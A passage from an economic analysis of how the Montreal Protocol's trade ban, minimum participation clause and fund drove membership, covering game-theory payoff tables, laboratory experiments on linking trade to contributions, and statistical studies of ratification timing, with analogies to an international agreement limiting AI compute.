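| b = 3, payoff from joining | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| b = 3, payoff from staying out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| b = 1, payoff from joining | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| b = 1, payoff from staying out | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

Cheap substitutes also lower the tipping point. If the cost of contributing fell from 5 to 3 while b stayed at 1, the tipping point would fall from 3.5 to 2.5, the same as if trade had become three times as valuable. If the cost fell below 2, countries would gain by joining even without a ban. The model therefore predicts universal membership of the ozone treaty both if the ban worked and if replacing CFCs turned out to be cheap.

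### Retaliation and the risk of joining first

The tipping point would be lower if outsiders could not retaliate. A large importer that puts a tariff on foreign goods can push down the price foreign sellers charge, so if its partner does not respond, it may earn a larger amount than b, called a. The partner, which leaves its own market open and faces a tariff abroad, earns d, even less than c.

Barrett and Dannenberg give no values for a and d, so this example assumes a = 3.5 and d = −1, with b = 3 as before. Without retaliation, the tipping point is then about 0.3, so one member is enough to make joining worthwhile for everyone else. If outsiders can retaliate, members earn c from them instead of a, and outsiders earn c from members instead of d. This makes membership worth less and staying out worth more, which raises the tipping point back to 2.5. The version with retaliation also matches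 the ozone treaty more closely, because Article 4 came to ban trade in the chemicals in both directions.

With retaliation, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries, so joining is risky. A government that thinks each of the four others has an even chance of joining would expect two to join. With b = 3, its expected payoff would then be 12 from joining and 15 from staying out. If it joined alone, it would get 2 instead of 17. All five could end up staying out, even though each would get 22 if they all joined.

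A minimum participation clause reduces that risk by delaying everyone's obligations. Suppose b = 3 and the treaty takes effect only when three countries have signed. If only two sign, neither has to contribute or restrict trade, and every country still gets 17. When a third signs, the treaty takes effect, and the fourth country gets 17 if it joins and 14 if it stays out. The fifth then has an even stronger reason to join, because it gets 22 if it joins and 13 if it doesn't. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, a country therefore cannot lose by signing.

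That guarantee depends on the last two countries joining promptly. While there are only three members, each gets 12, less than it had before the treaty. The negotiators could require four signatures, since four members would get 17 each even if the fifth never joined. But then any two countries could block the treaty by refusing to sign.

### A country that can supply itself

Barrett and Dannenberg assume that all countries lose equally from the ban. A country that makes a banned good itself would lose less. The following extension uses their formula but is not in their paper.

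Suppose one country can make most of what it needs, so trade with each member is worth only 0.5 to it. If the other four countries have joined, it gets 12 by joining and 13 by staying out. The ban alone will therefore not lead it to join, even though every possible trading partner is a member.

With the ban, a payment of slightly more than 1 would persuade the remaining country to join. Without it, the payment would have to be more than 3. Each of the four members would pay about 0.25 and gain 2 from the newcomer's contribution. In this example, the ban brings in the countries that depend on trade and lowers the payment needed to bring in the remaining one.

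Negotiators would spend less if they signed up the trade-dependent countries first, because the self-sufficient country needs a larger payment when there are fewer other members. With three other members instead of four, it would need more than 2, and with two it would need more than 3. India, which had planned to expand its own CFC production, resembled the self-sufficient country more than a state that imported all its refrigerants did. In a compute agreement, a country with its own chip industry would be like the self-sufficient country, and the payment it needed would rise as that industry improved.

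But paying for the newcomer is itself a public good, because each member would prefer the other three to pay. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that this happened with ozone. Once the treaty promised compensation, the difficulty shifted from getting rich countries to cut their own use of the chemicals to getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere.

Eichner and Pethig (2015) also studied countries that differ, using a model of fuel use and climate damage with two groups. They found that threatening an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on how different the groups were. In some cases an embargo would have sustained a global agreement, but outsiders had no reason to believe that members would impose it. Payments between members could make the threat believable in some of those cases. A fund may therefore strengthen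 a ban as well as compensate countries that the ban would not induce to join.

### Would members carry out the threat?

A ban also lowers the payoffs of the countries that impose it. In the example with b = 3, suppose four countries have joined and the fifth has not. Each member gets 17 if they enforce the ban, but 20 if all four keep trading with the outsider. An outsider that expects them to keep trading has little reason to join.

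Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that threats usually become less believable as the punishment gets more severe. He considers the ozone ban an exception because it prevented leakage, which gave members a reason to enforce it even if it persuaded nobody to join.

Suppose, in the same example, that trade with the outsider allowed its factories to cancel out two members' contributions. Each member would then lose 4 and gain only 3 from the trade, so the members as a group would want to enforce the ban. Leakage makes it harder for any country to act alone, but Barrett points out that it also gives a group of countries the motive to punish outsiders.

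He overstated the case in 2008 when he wrote that the parties never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough. The import ban began in 1990, and India did not join until 1992.

Some threats are believable because they hurt mainly the target. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, which had been closely contested in the previous presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which allows its members to bar a country that breaks its limits from selling emission permits. If that country were a large seller, barring it would raise the price of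 permits for other members, so they might prefer not to do it.

Refusing to sell chips would have a similar drawback, since the members' own firms would lose customers. Members would be more likely to accept this loss if they had limited their own computing and feared that developers would move to countries without limits. A government that had not accepted limits would have no such leakage to prevent, although it might refuse to sell for military reasons.

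A treaty that demands more needs a stronger threat. In the model, a higher cost of contributing raises α − β, so the ban has to take away more trade to outweigh it. *Trade sanctions and green trade liberalization* (2010) similarly finds that a punitive tariff secures compliance with environmental standards if the standards are not too strict relative to the damage that pollution causes. Barrett's 1999 article concludes that cooperation is often hardest where countries have the most to gain from it.

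The same article argues that a threat strong enough to stop countries leaving should also stop them cheating, because a member that breaks the rules gains at most what it would gain by leaving. Barrett's example is Russia, which threatened not to comply with the ozone treaty. The other parties hinted that they would restrict its trade, and in his account this worked. But members can punish only the cheating they detect, so the argument is weaker for a compute agreement if a government could hide a data centre.

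Excluded countries may also regard the punishment as unfair. Barrett warns that harsh trade restrictions to support an unfair climate treaty could start a trade war. He thinks the ozone treaty's payments helped make its threat of trade restrictions fair, because some poor countries had little interest of their own in protecting the ozone layer.

### Climate clubs

The best-known proposal to apply this reasoning elsewhere is Nordhaus's climate club. Its members would agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Because the tariff would be uniform, customs officers would not have to work out how much carbon went into making each product. In Nordhaus's model, no country joins the club without a tariff, but a fairly low tariff attracts high participation at carbon prices of up to $50 per ton.

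He assumes that non-members do not retaliate. In the lecture slides *Coercive Trade Agreements for Climate Change*, Barrett calls it implausible that countries could commit to not retaliating. Governments hold back from tariffs because they expect others to do the same, so a country that has just been hit with one has little reason to keep such a promise.

Hagen and Schneider tested how much retaliation matters. They divided the world economy into 15 regions and calculated the results of all 32,767 possible coalitions, with tariffs from 1% to 10%. Without retaliation, tariffs made every coalition more stable. With retaliation, they made large coalitions more stable and small ones less stable. If there are N countries and all are alike, the dividing line between small and large is (N + 1)/2 members. For five countries, that is three members, so each member has two partners, which matches the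 first term in Barrett and Dannenberg's tipping point.

In the simulations, a coalition needed well over half of world GDP before tariffs helped it grow. If a ton of carbon dioxide was assumed to do $50 of damage worldwide, a coalition with 32% of world GDP was stable when nobody used tariffs, but it collapsed if it introduced them and outsiders retaliated. A tariff of 6% or more could still hold together a coalition that already included every region, but having no coalition at all was also stable.

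This gives a group of willing countries a reason to wait before penalising outsiders. The ozone negotiators did so by having their treaty take effect only once it covered two thirds of world consumption. A compute agreement might reach a similar share with few members if they made most of the world's advanced chips, but an excluded country could retaliate by restricting exports of other goods the members need. Hagen and Schneider cite a study in which Böhringer and Rutherford found that even a trade war would not be a credible way to force the United States back into the Paris Agreement, because the country has too much power in world markets. The same could be true of any country with as large an economy.

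### How sanctions can impede cooperation

The models so far treat the threat to stop trading as the main source of pressure on outsiders. Countries can also threaten to stop cooperating, but *Trade sanctions in international environmental policy* (Cirone and Urpelainen, 2013) shows that trade sanctions can make this second threat less believable.

Trade sanctions can weaken a country's power to push others into tightening their environmental rules. A country that cares a lot about the environment, but loses business to foreign polluters whenever it tightens its own rules, can credibly threaten to relax them unless others tighten theirs. Sanctions protect its firms from unfair competition, so it loses less business by keeping its rules and would now keep them whatever the others did. Once the others realise this, they can carry on polluting without worrying that it will relax its rules in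 response.

Cirone and Urpelainen use their models to interpret the history of ozone protection and overfishing, and they doubt that carbon tariffs would enforce cooperation on climate. They agree with Barrett that sanctions reduce the damage from leakage. Barrett thinks this is why members would enforce a ban, but Cirone and Urpelainen think it might make outsiders feel safe waiting.

Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much the outsider needs the trade. In the example with b = 3, an outsider facing four members loses 12 in trade, so it would join even if it were certain the members would keep contributing. With b = 0.5 it loses only 2, and the fear that other countries might give up could have done more to make it join. The objection is therefore most serious for countries that can supply themselves.

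For AI, whether a government can credibly threaten to resume its largest training runs also depends on why it accepts limits on them. The threat is credible, with or without a trade ban, if the government accepted limits only because its rivals had done so, but not if it would restrict those runs whatever its rivals did.

### Rivals who want to stay ahead

Nordhaus assumes that each country maximises its own economic welfare, and Barrett and Dannenberg assume that each country cares only about its own payoff. Military rivals, however, may care more about which of them is ahead than about their own gains.

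In the table, if b = 1 and four countries have already joined, a fifth that joins gets 14, as does every other member. If it stays out, it gets 13 and the members get 11 each. A country that cares only about its own payoff joins for the extra 1, but a rival that wants to be ahead might give that up for a lead of 2. With b = 3, staying out still gets it 13, but the members get 17 each, so the rival also has a reason to join. A ban can therefore work on a rival, but it may have to take away much more trade than the tipping-point formula implies.

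The model also fixes the advantage of not contributing at 3, however many countries join. That may be reasonable for refrigerants, but being the only country without limits on a technology with military uses could be worth far more than being one of many. With b = 1, the last outsider loses 4 from the ban, so it would refuse to join if being the only outsider were worth more than 4. Other governments might foresee this and decline to join. A payment could in principle make up the difference, but members would be giving money to a military rival, and they would have to pay more the greater the advantage it gave up.

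## Laboratory experiments on trade bans and joining

If a trade ban hurts outsiders enough, the model has two stable outcomes, one in which every country joins and one in which none does. The model does not determine which one people would reach, so Barrett and Dannenberg tested this by giving the same choices to 600 undergraduates at two German universities and paying them according to the results.

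The students played at computers in anonymous groups of five that stayed together for 25 rounds. In each round, every player handed in either a red card, which meant contributing to the public good, or a black card, which meant not contributing. Students saw only tables of the tokens they would earn from each combination of cards, and the instructions did not use the words "trade" or "public good". A player who averaged 20 tokens a round earned €20.

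For the first five rounds, everyone had free trade whichever card they played, so a black card always earned 3 tokens more than a red one. The group then voted on whether to link trade to contributions. In the linked game, players who played black cards lost their trade with players who played red ones. Groups voted again every five rounds, four times in all.

As in the earlier worked example, trade with each partner was worth either 3 tokens, with a tipping point of three contributors, or 1 token, with a tipping point of four. Half of the groups played with each value.

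### One vote or a binding majority

The groups also voted under different rules. Under the "unilateral" rule, one vote for linking imposed it on all five players, who could then play either card. This is roughly what happens when one government starts penalising outsiders and hopes others will follow.

The "multilateral" rule worked like a minimum participation clause. Linking needed three votes out of five when trade was valuable and four when it was not. If the vote passed, everyone who had voted for linking had to play red for the next five rounds, while the others could still choose whether to play red. A player who voted against linking but played red kept full trade, much like a state that stays outside the Montreal Protocol but qualifies to trade under paragraph 8 of Article 4.

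A third rule, "majority", required the same number of votes but did not oblige anyone to play red. Combining two values of trade with three voting rules gave six treatments of 20 groups each.

### What the groups did

When trade was valuable, 19 of the 20 groups under the unilateral rule tried linking, and 15 of them coordinated very successfully. When trade was worth little, all 20 tried it, but fewer than half succeeded. Groups under the multilateral rule were slower to link, but those that did nearly always succeeded. The table gives Barrett and Dannenberg's results for linked groups in the five rounds after the first vote and the five after the last. A fully cooperating group could earn at most 22 tokens per player per round when trade was valuable and 14 when it was worth little.

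| Value of trade, voting rule | Linked after first vote | Red cards | Tokens per round | Linked after last vote | Red cards | Tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, unilateral | 16 of 20 | 85% | 18.9 | 16 of 20 | 94% | 21.7 |
| High, majority | 7 of 20 | 97% | 21.2 | 17 of 20 | 97% | 21.4 |
| High, multilateral | 10 of 20 | 98% | 21.4 | 19 of 20 | 99% | 21.6 |
| Low, unilateral | 20 of 20 | 58% | 10.8 | 15 of 20 | 72% | 12.4 |
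| Low, majority | 5 of 20 | 86% | 12.4 | 8 of 20 | 90% | 13.2 |
| Low, multilateral | 8 of 20 | 100% | 14.0 | 15 of 20 | 100% | 14.0 |

Cooperation without linking was poor and got worse. In the first five rounds, players contributed 40% to 49% of the time, depending on the treatment. In groups that were still unlinked at the end, they contributed 17% to 36% of the time.

Under the unilateral rule, linked groups did not earn more, even when they contributed more. After the first vote in the high-value treatment, linked groups contributed 85% of the time and unlinked groups 37%, but both earned 18.9 tokens a round because lost trade cancelled out the whole gain. In the low-value treatment, the 20 groups earned less after linking (10.8 tokens) than before (11.3).

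Groups rarely recovered from a failed attempt. In 15 of 18 cases under the unilateral rule, they either kept linking and failing or went back to the unlinked game. Under the multilateral rule, a group that had not yet linked still had a good chance of linking later. Across linked and unlinked groups, players in the low-value treatment earned an average of about 13 tokens a round after the last vote under the multilateral rule and 11.8 under the unilateral one. When trade was valuable, the gap was small and not statistically significant, but the worst-performing quarter of groups still did better under the multilateral rule.

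The majority rule helps explain why. Requiring more votes without binding the voters worked no better than letting one player decide. The journal version of the study, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2022), concludes that success requires a majority both to agree and to commit itself. The ozone treaty's minimum participation clause had both features, but a joint declaration by chip-making countries in favour of a trade ban would have only the agreement.

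### Why players voted against linking

Under the multilateral rule, a player could not lose by voting to link, but many voted against it, perhaps because they assumed the other players would behave the same way with or without linking. If trade is valuable and a player expects two of the other four to play red in either case, that player would expect to earn 21 tokens from a black card in the unlinked game and 12 from a red card in the linked game. This comparison leaves out the effect of linking on the other players' choices.

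Answers to a questionnaire after the game fit this explanation. Students under the multilateral rule who never played the linked game expected similar behaviour in both games, whereas those who had played it expected a difference. The students who had played it may simply have learned this from playing.

Under the multilateral rule, students were also more likely to vote against linking if their partners had contributed in the first round. They had less reason to think they needed a penalty, although voluntary contributions usually fell later. Governments could make the same mistake about voluntary limits on AI if the first year or two went well.

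### Unequal players who can hit back

All players were equally powerful in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. *Climate clubs in the laboratory* (Casari and Tavoni, 2024) tested a club whose members differed in size. Its 315 participants, students at the University of Bologna, played 30 rounds in groups of three, each with a small, a medium and a large player.

Each player received 12 points a round and either kept them all or contributed them all. A contribution from the large player gave everyone in the group 8 points, one from the medium player 6, and one from the small player 4. If all three contributed, each got 18.

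In the club version, players could choose a "treaty" option, which committed them to contribute if at least one other player also chose it, and to punish anyone who did not contribute. Punishers gave up 1 point per target, and each target lost 8 points if small, 5 if medium and 2 if large. Players who had not contributed could retaliate at the same rates.

The club raised contributions from 43.5% to 56.5%, but the difference was only marginally significant in the main test. Average earnings fell from 14.8 to 13.7 points because punishment and retaliation took away more points than the extra contributions added. The small player did worst, earning 12.8 points on average, compared with 15.3 without the club. The large player's earnings barely changed.

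The payoffs suggest why the club performed so much worse than Barrett and Dannenberg's binding majority. A large player saved 4 points by not contributing and lost 4 if both of the others punished it, so even the full penalty gave it no reason to contribute. A small player that joined the punishment took 2 points from the large one and risked losing 8 in return. Two of the three players could form a club and bind themselves to enforce it, but this did not make up for the weak penalty. A compute agreement among small chip importers would be in a similar position against a country that produced most of its own chips.

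Punishment worked better in *Sanctions and international interaction improve cooperation to avert climate change* (Grimalda, Belianin and colleagues, 2022). The experiment had 128 groups of six students from Germany, Russia or both. Over ten rounds, players paid into a fund to reduce the risk of losing 75% of the money they had kept. A fund of 2,100 tokens removed the risk, and a smaller one reduced it in proportion. In half of the groups, players could also pay to reduce each other's savings, and the damage grew more than proportionally when several players targeted the same person.

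With sanctions, 86% of groups paid in more than the amount that would have maximised their expected earnings, compared with 34% without sanctions. Sanctions had a clear effect in all-German groups, but a smaller and not statistically significant effect in all-Russian groups. Mixed groups with sanctions cooperated about as much as the high-contributing German groups, whether or not the students knew that some of their partners were foreign.

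This result is encouraging for cooperation between countries with different habits of punishment, but the experiment did not directly test the effect of excluding non-members. Players punished individuals as they saw fit, and no one could end a penalty by joining an agreement. Many groups also paid more than was worthwhile on average, so their higher contributions did not necessarily leave them better off.

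### Joining without a penalty

Players may also care about who sets the rules. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) compared several kinds of coalition that could not punish outsiders.

In the first, members had to contribute the amount that was best for the coalition as a whole. In a coalition of three, each member had to give three times what a self-interested player would give alone, which cost nine times as much because the cost rose with the square of the contribution. Few players joined, and the total gain among all players was small.

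Smaller required contributions did not attract more members, contrary to what theory predicted. More players joined, and they contributed more, when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding on all members. When every player had to take part in proposing the minimum, groups often came close to the best possible result.

These findings bear on what "equal terms" might mean for China. A say in the rules attracted players, but lighter duties did not, which suggests that more generous limits would be a poor substitute for giving China a vote on the limits. However, when every member has a say in this way, the most reluctant one sets the standard for all.

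Members may also dislike paying for enforcement. Dannenberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which McEvoy and colleagues (2008) let coalition members fund an outside enforcer to hold them to their commitments. Average contributions fell, contrary to theory.

### From students to states

Governments negotiated only one Montreal Protocol, so nobody can observe how it would have fared without its participation threshold. In a laboratory, researchers can change one rule and run the game again with new groups. Barrett and Dannenberg's results are therefore good evidence that binding commitments help people coordinate when the penalty is large enough. They also show that a trade penalty can bring in nearly everyone without a fund. The experiments can't establish whether the ozone ban's penalty was large enough to do this, because the experimenters chose the value of trade.

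An obvious limitation of these experiments is their reliance on students. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, reviewed 165 sources, of which 158 were empirical studies. In 92 of these studies, all the participants were students, and only 21 included groups of particular interest, such as climate policymakers or people in affected communities. Most games also prevented players from communicating, whereas diplomats may negotiate for years. Communication can increase cooperation, so the experiments may make agreement look harder than it is.

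Other simplifications probably make it look easier. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, the software withheld trade from players with black cards and prevented those bound by the multilateral rule from cheating, but a real agreement could guarantee neither.

The five players were also interchangeable, so any three or four of them could make the linked game work, but some states matter far more than others. According to the Berlin School of Economics, Hagen and Schneider's 2021 study of trade sanctions found that a climate club could not do without either Europe or the United States. Large states can also try to win over countries outside a club. In *Power and Planet*, a tabletop exercise at the Washington think tank CSIS, players representing the G7 and its partners announced a climate club with border measures, while those representing China offered support for the position of emerging markets.

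Unlike military rivals, the students also had no reason to care who was ahead, because they earned money only for their own tokens.

Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment did not include payments to reluctant players, so it cannot show what the Multilateral Fund added. A computer simulation, *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, suggests that rewards matter most for starting cooperation and sanctions for maintaining it. Combining the two worked best where cooperation was hardest to achieve. That fits the ozone treaty's use of both, but the simulated players followed rules the researchers had written.

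Finally, players had no way to replace the lost trade, whereas a country cut off from chips might build its own factories. The trade was worth as much in round 25 as in round 1, however long a player had gone without joining.

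## Statistical studies of when countries ratified

To judge whether the Montreal Protocol's trade ban mattered, economists have studied when governments ratified the treaty and its amendments. Every country eventually joined, so researchers have to rely on differences in timing, which were large. Rich countries took an average of 4.7 years to ratify the 1987 protocol and Article 5 parties took 6.9, according to *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023).

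### No comparison group

Researchers cannot measure the trade ban's effect on ratification by comparing countries that faced it with similar countries that didn't. The ban was in the 1987 text, so no government ever decided whether to join a version of the treaty without it, and the ban was set to apply to all non-members from the same dates.

Comparing ratifications before and after the London meeting of June 1990, when governments promised the fund, would not isolate the fund's effect, because other changes could also explain a rise. The import ban had begun only five months earlier, and governments tightened the treaty's limits at the same meeting. The evidence against CFCs was also growing stronger, and firms were developing substitutes.

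Researchers compare countries by how much the ban threatened them. Countries that traded heavily with members had more to lose, so if the ban influenced ratification, they should have ratified sooner than countries that traded little, especially once their main trading partners had joined.

Even a pattern like this can mislead, because countries may act at the same time without influencing one another. News of the ozone hole reached all governments at about the same time, so some would have ratified close together even if each had ignored the others.

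### Did one ratification lead to another?

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, treated ratification as a game in which every government decides in each period whether to take part. In the model, the net benefit of membership rises over time, but other countries' decisions can hasten or delay a government's ratification.

Ratification may be a strategic complement, meaning it becomes more attractive as other countries join, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's model of a trade ban. It may instead be a strategic substitute, meaning it becomes less attractive as others join, perhaps because a country already gets enough protection without joining. Wagner used the actual ratification dates to estimate which effect was present, then ran experiments on the estimated model to explore the causes.

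*The Participation Dilemma*, a survey by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa of statistical research on environmental treaties, reports that Wagner found strong complementarity, meaning that ratification by some countries encouraged others to ratify. This brought ratification forward by an average of 12%, or 208 days. The main reasons were trade and economic dependence, the risk to a country's reputation and to its cooperation on other issues, and fairness. Economic dependence seemed to have the strongest effect. Trade relationships cut the time to ratification by 11%, which suggests that they account for most of the 12%.

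If 208 days is 12% of the total, countries that ignored one another would have taken about 4.7 years to ratify, and the influence of other countries reduced this to about 4.2. Seven months is a fairly small effect for a ban that some people credit with the treaty's universal membership. But in a model where the benefit of joining keeps rising, most countries will join eventually, so the influence of others mainly changes when they join.

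The estimate may also miss part of the ban's effect. The minimum participation clause had brought in the biggest markets before the ban began, so from the start the ban closed those markets to every country still outside the Protocol. To the extent that this put the same pressure on all of those countries, the estimate would miss it, because it measures how countries responded to new members.

Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, came to a different conclusion. They estimated the probability that a country had ratified, using a probit model that allowed countries' decisions to depend on one another. They rejected free riding as a motive for not ratifying, but found little influence between countries.

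The two studies agree that free riding did not dominate, but they disagree about whether ratifications encouraged more ratifications. Their different types of data may explain this. Suppose a researcher records only whether each country had ratified by the end of 1990. If pressure from trading partners moved a country's ratification from October 1991 to March 1991, the record would show "no" either way. An average shift of seven months would change the record only for countries that would otherwise have ratified soon after the cut-off. Wagner's method used ratification dates, which contain more information, so it was more likely to detect an effect of this size.

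Researchers also have to decide in advance which countries are likely to influence which. According to Bellelli and colleagues, most studies give more weight to some foreign ratifications than others, based on trade, distance, diplomatic ties or the size of each economy. If the United States influenced Brazil but the researcher assumed that Argentina did, the study could miss that influence.

A test that looks for dependence between countries' decisions could also miss free riding. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model without a ban, a country gains the same amount by not contributing however many others contribute, so its government would free ride without responding to other countries' decisions.

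Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, applied a model similar to Wagner's to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020. In their model, countries differ, can leave as well as join, and are unsure how much they will gain when others ratify. In the simulations, mechanisms that strengthen complementarity lead to full membership sooner. These results can help negotiators estimate the value of a bandwagon effect, but they are not evidence that the ozone ban created one.

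### Trade ties or the trade ban?

In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2021) reads Wagner as arguing that the treaty's trade measures promoted full participation. The importance of trade ties in Wagner's results supports this. But every country in the ozone data faced the ban, so the data cannot show whether trading partners would have influenced one another without it.

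Other treaties provide a rough check. Bellelli and colleagues report that Neumayer (2002) compared six treaties across 175 countries. How much a country traded helped explain ratification only for the three treaties that restrict trade: the Montreal Protocol, a convention on endangered species and one on hazardous chemicals. It had no statistically significant effect for the Kyoto Protocol, the Convention on Biological Diversity or the Cartagena Protocol, which covers genetically modified organisms. This is what one would expect if trade mattered because of the restrictions.

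The survey also includes evidence against this interpretation. Sauquet (2014) found that countries' decisions to ratify the Kyoto Protocol depended partly on their partners in trade and in green investment projects, even though Kyoto did not ban trade with non-members. Trading partners can influence each other through lobbying, sharing information or worries about reputation, and these influences could explain some of the trade effect that Wagner measured.

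In a sample of 258 environmental agreements, the probability that a country would ratify rose by as much as 80% if all its neighbours did. Bellelli et al. (2023) also found that countries' decisions were connected, and recommended that negotiators get key countries to ratify early.

Economic dependence can also work against a treaty. The European Union promoted the Cartagena Protocol, while the United States opposed it as a threat to its farm exports. Schneider and Urpelainen (2013) found that the more a country depended on either power, economically or diplomatically, the more closely it followed that power's position. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about a compute agreement, similar dependence could divide other countries between them.

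### Treaties with and without trade rules

Researchers can ask why some treaties attract more members than others, instead of why countries joined one treaty at different times. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* does this for 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. It counts 28 kinds of provision that restrict trade and 20 that encourage it, then examines how many countries joined each treaty after it took effect.

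Among treaties of similar length and age, each additional provision restricting trade was associated with about 15% more countries joining later. Provisions that encouraged trade made no clear difference. The pattern also held among treaties on the same subject, so differences between subjects, such as pollution treaties containing more trade rules than river treaties, do not fully explain it.

Negotiators may restrict trade mainly when the founding members have large markets, which attract members anyway. Controlling for the combined size of the founders' economies reduced the link between restrictions and later membership by more than a third but did not eliminate it. The count of trade restrictions also includes much milder rules than a ban on trade with non-members, such as requiring exporters to get the importing country's consent.

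Treaties that offered funding, technical assistance or lighter obligations for developing countries also gained more members. Bellelli and colleagues report similar results for assistance, from a study of 220 treaties and 162 countries, and for funds, from another study. Comparisons across treaties therefore provide about as much evidence for the fund as for the trade rules. The Montreal Protocol had both, and these comparisons cannot show how much each contributed to its membership.

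### Trade deals with ozone clauses

Some governments have used trade agreements to get their partners to accept ozone commitments. Lundberg and colleagues found 44 regional trade agreements that require signatories to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Montreal Protocol. The earliest, which took effect in 1994, were the North American Free Trade Agreement and a common market in eastern and southern Africa. Unlike the Protocol's trade ban, these agreements cover many kinds of goods, so a government that breaks an ozone clause could lose much more than its supply of refrigerants.

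The researchers tested whether these agreements sped up ratification of the four amendments that the parties adopted between 1990 and 1999. They left out the 1987 protocol because most countries had joined it before any of the clauses existed.

They estimated a hazard rate, which here means the chance that a country ratifies in a given year if it has not already done so. One of their models has the form

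hazard = baseline × exp(β₁ × trade agreements + β₂ × ozone clauses + other factors)

The baseline can change from year to year. The other factors are income group, region and Article 5 status. For the London Amendment, β₁ is 0.307 and β₂ is 0.260. Signing one trade agreement with an ozone clause therefore multiplies a country's hazard by exp(0.307 + 0.260), or about 1.76. This would raise a 10% annual chance of ratifying to nearly 18% and shorten the expected wait from ten years to less than six.

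A second model compares each country with itself in earlier years. The table gives the estimated increase in the yearly chance of ratifying.

| Amendment | Each trade agreement, first model | Each trade agreement, second model | Each ozone clause, first model | Each ozone clause, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 36% | 45% | 30% | 22% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 14% | 33% | 34% | 180% |
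| Montreal, 1997 | 5% | 61% | 10% | 112% |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8% | 48% | 16% | 77% |

None of the estimates for ozone clauses is statistically significant in the first model, but all of them are in the second, and most are much larger. Lundberg and colleagues prefer the second model because it removes the effect of permanent differences between countries, such as a long tradition of joining treaties.

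The second model may overstate the effect of trade agreements. A country leaves the data once it ratifies, so ratification always comes in its last year. The number of trade agreements it has signed cannot fall, so that number is usually highest in the last year too. The model adjusts for trends that all countries share, but if a country's count rose faster than average, its trade agreements could appear to have led it to ratify when they merely came first. The first model's smaller estimates are probably a safer guide.

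Neither model can rule out that some governments were becoming more open to international agreements of every kind. A government that already planned to ratify an amendment would also have found it easy to accept an ozone clause. The results are consistent with trade pressure speeding up ratification, but are too uncertain to show by how much.

The researchers also found that in the three years after a trade agreement without an ozone clause, countries used more CFCs than before relative to their treaty limits, although on average they stayed within them. Ozone clauses more than offset this increase. For CFCs and halons, clauses enforceable through the trade agreement's dispute procedure worked no better than unenforceable ones. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that enforcement made little difference because most countries were already complying. A compute agreement might face many more breaches,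 so unenforceable clauses might not work as well.

### Did the treaty produce the substitutes?

If firms had already developed cheap substitutes for CFCs by 1987, the trade ban might deserve little credit. Rabe (2026) stresses that some major American firms were building expertise and patents in the next generation of chemicals, and saw the treaty as a way to speed up the use of those chemicals worldwide.

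Dugoua tested whether the innovation came before or after the treaty. She identified 14 chemicals that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, then counted how often they appeared in American patents and in scientific articles. For comparison, she used hazardous air pollutants, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone.

Few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the numbers were not rising much. Relative to the comparison group, patents then rose by 400% and articles by 500%. Dugoua also used synthetic control, which compares the substitutes with a weighted mix of the other chemicals, and found smaller increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. Both methods show a large increase, but its size is uncertain.

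Patents rose gradually after governments signed, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Dugoua argues that if firms had made their discoveries earlier and kept them secret until the signing, they would have rushed to file patents immediately afterwards, because competitors were working on the same chemicals and secrets were hard to keep.

The history of the research also makes a hidden breakthrough unlikely. Chemists had known about many of the candidate molecules for decades, but they still had to find out whether the chemicals were toxic, how to make them cheaply in bulk, and how to adapt existing equipment to use them. Manufacturers had started this work in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981, when they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation.

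Rabe and Dugoua may both be right, since American firms could have been ahead of their competitors in 1987 and still had most of the development work left to do. Dugoua's results also support the recollection of Stephen Andersen, the former US environmental official, that companies found far more alternatives after governments signed than they had disclosed before.

Some of the increase may have come from stronger science, since researchers firmly linked CFCs to the ozone hole in March 1988. Dugoua checked whether consumer pressure explained the increase, and found a similar rise in patents for chemicals not used in consumer products. But the new evidence would also have led firms to expect stricter regulation, and this check does not rule out that explanation. Her study also cannot separate the effect of the trade ban from that of the CFC limits, because governments announced both in the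 same treaty.

Her findings also make ratification dates harder to interpret. Each country that joined enlarged the market for substitutes, which encouraged firms to improve them and made it cheaper for the next country to join. Each ratification could therefore have increased other countries' incentive to ratify even if the treaty had contained no trade ban. For AI, limits on computing might similarly encourage research into safer or more efficient systems. But more efficient systems would also let developers do more with the computing they were still allowed, which could weaken the limits as well as make them easier to accept.

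### Producing more before the treaty

The prospect of a treaty can also encourage the activity it is meant to reduce. The Montreal Protocol set each country's limits as a percentage of what it had produced and consumed in 1986. A country that expected this kind of rule could get a higher limit by producing more before governments fixed the baseline.

Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, examined whether output of the two main CFCs changed in anticipation of the treaty. World production fell by an average of 3.5% a year between 1974 and 1982, after scientists first warned about the ozone layer. It then grew by 6.2% a year from 1983 to 1987, while governments were negotiating.

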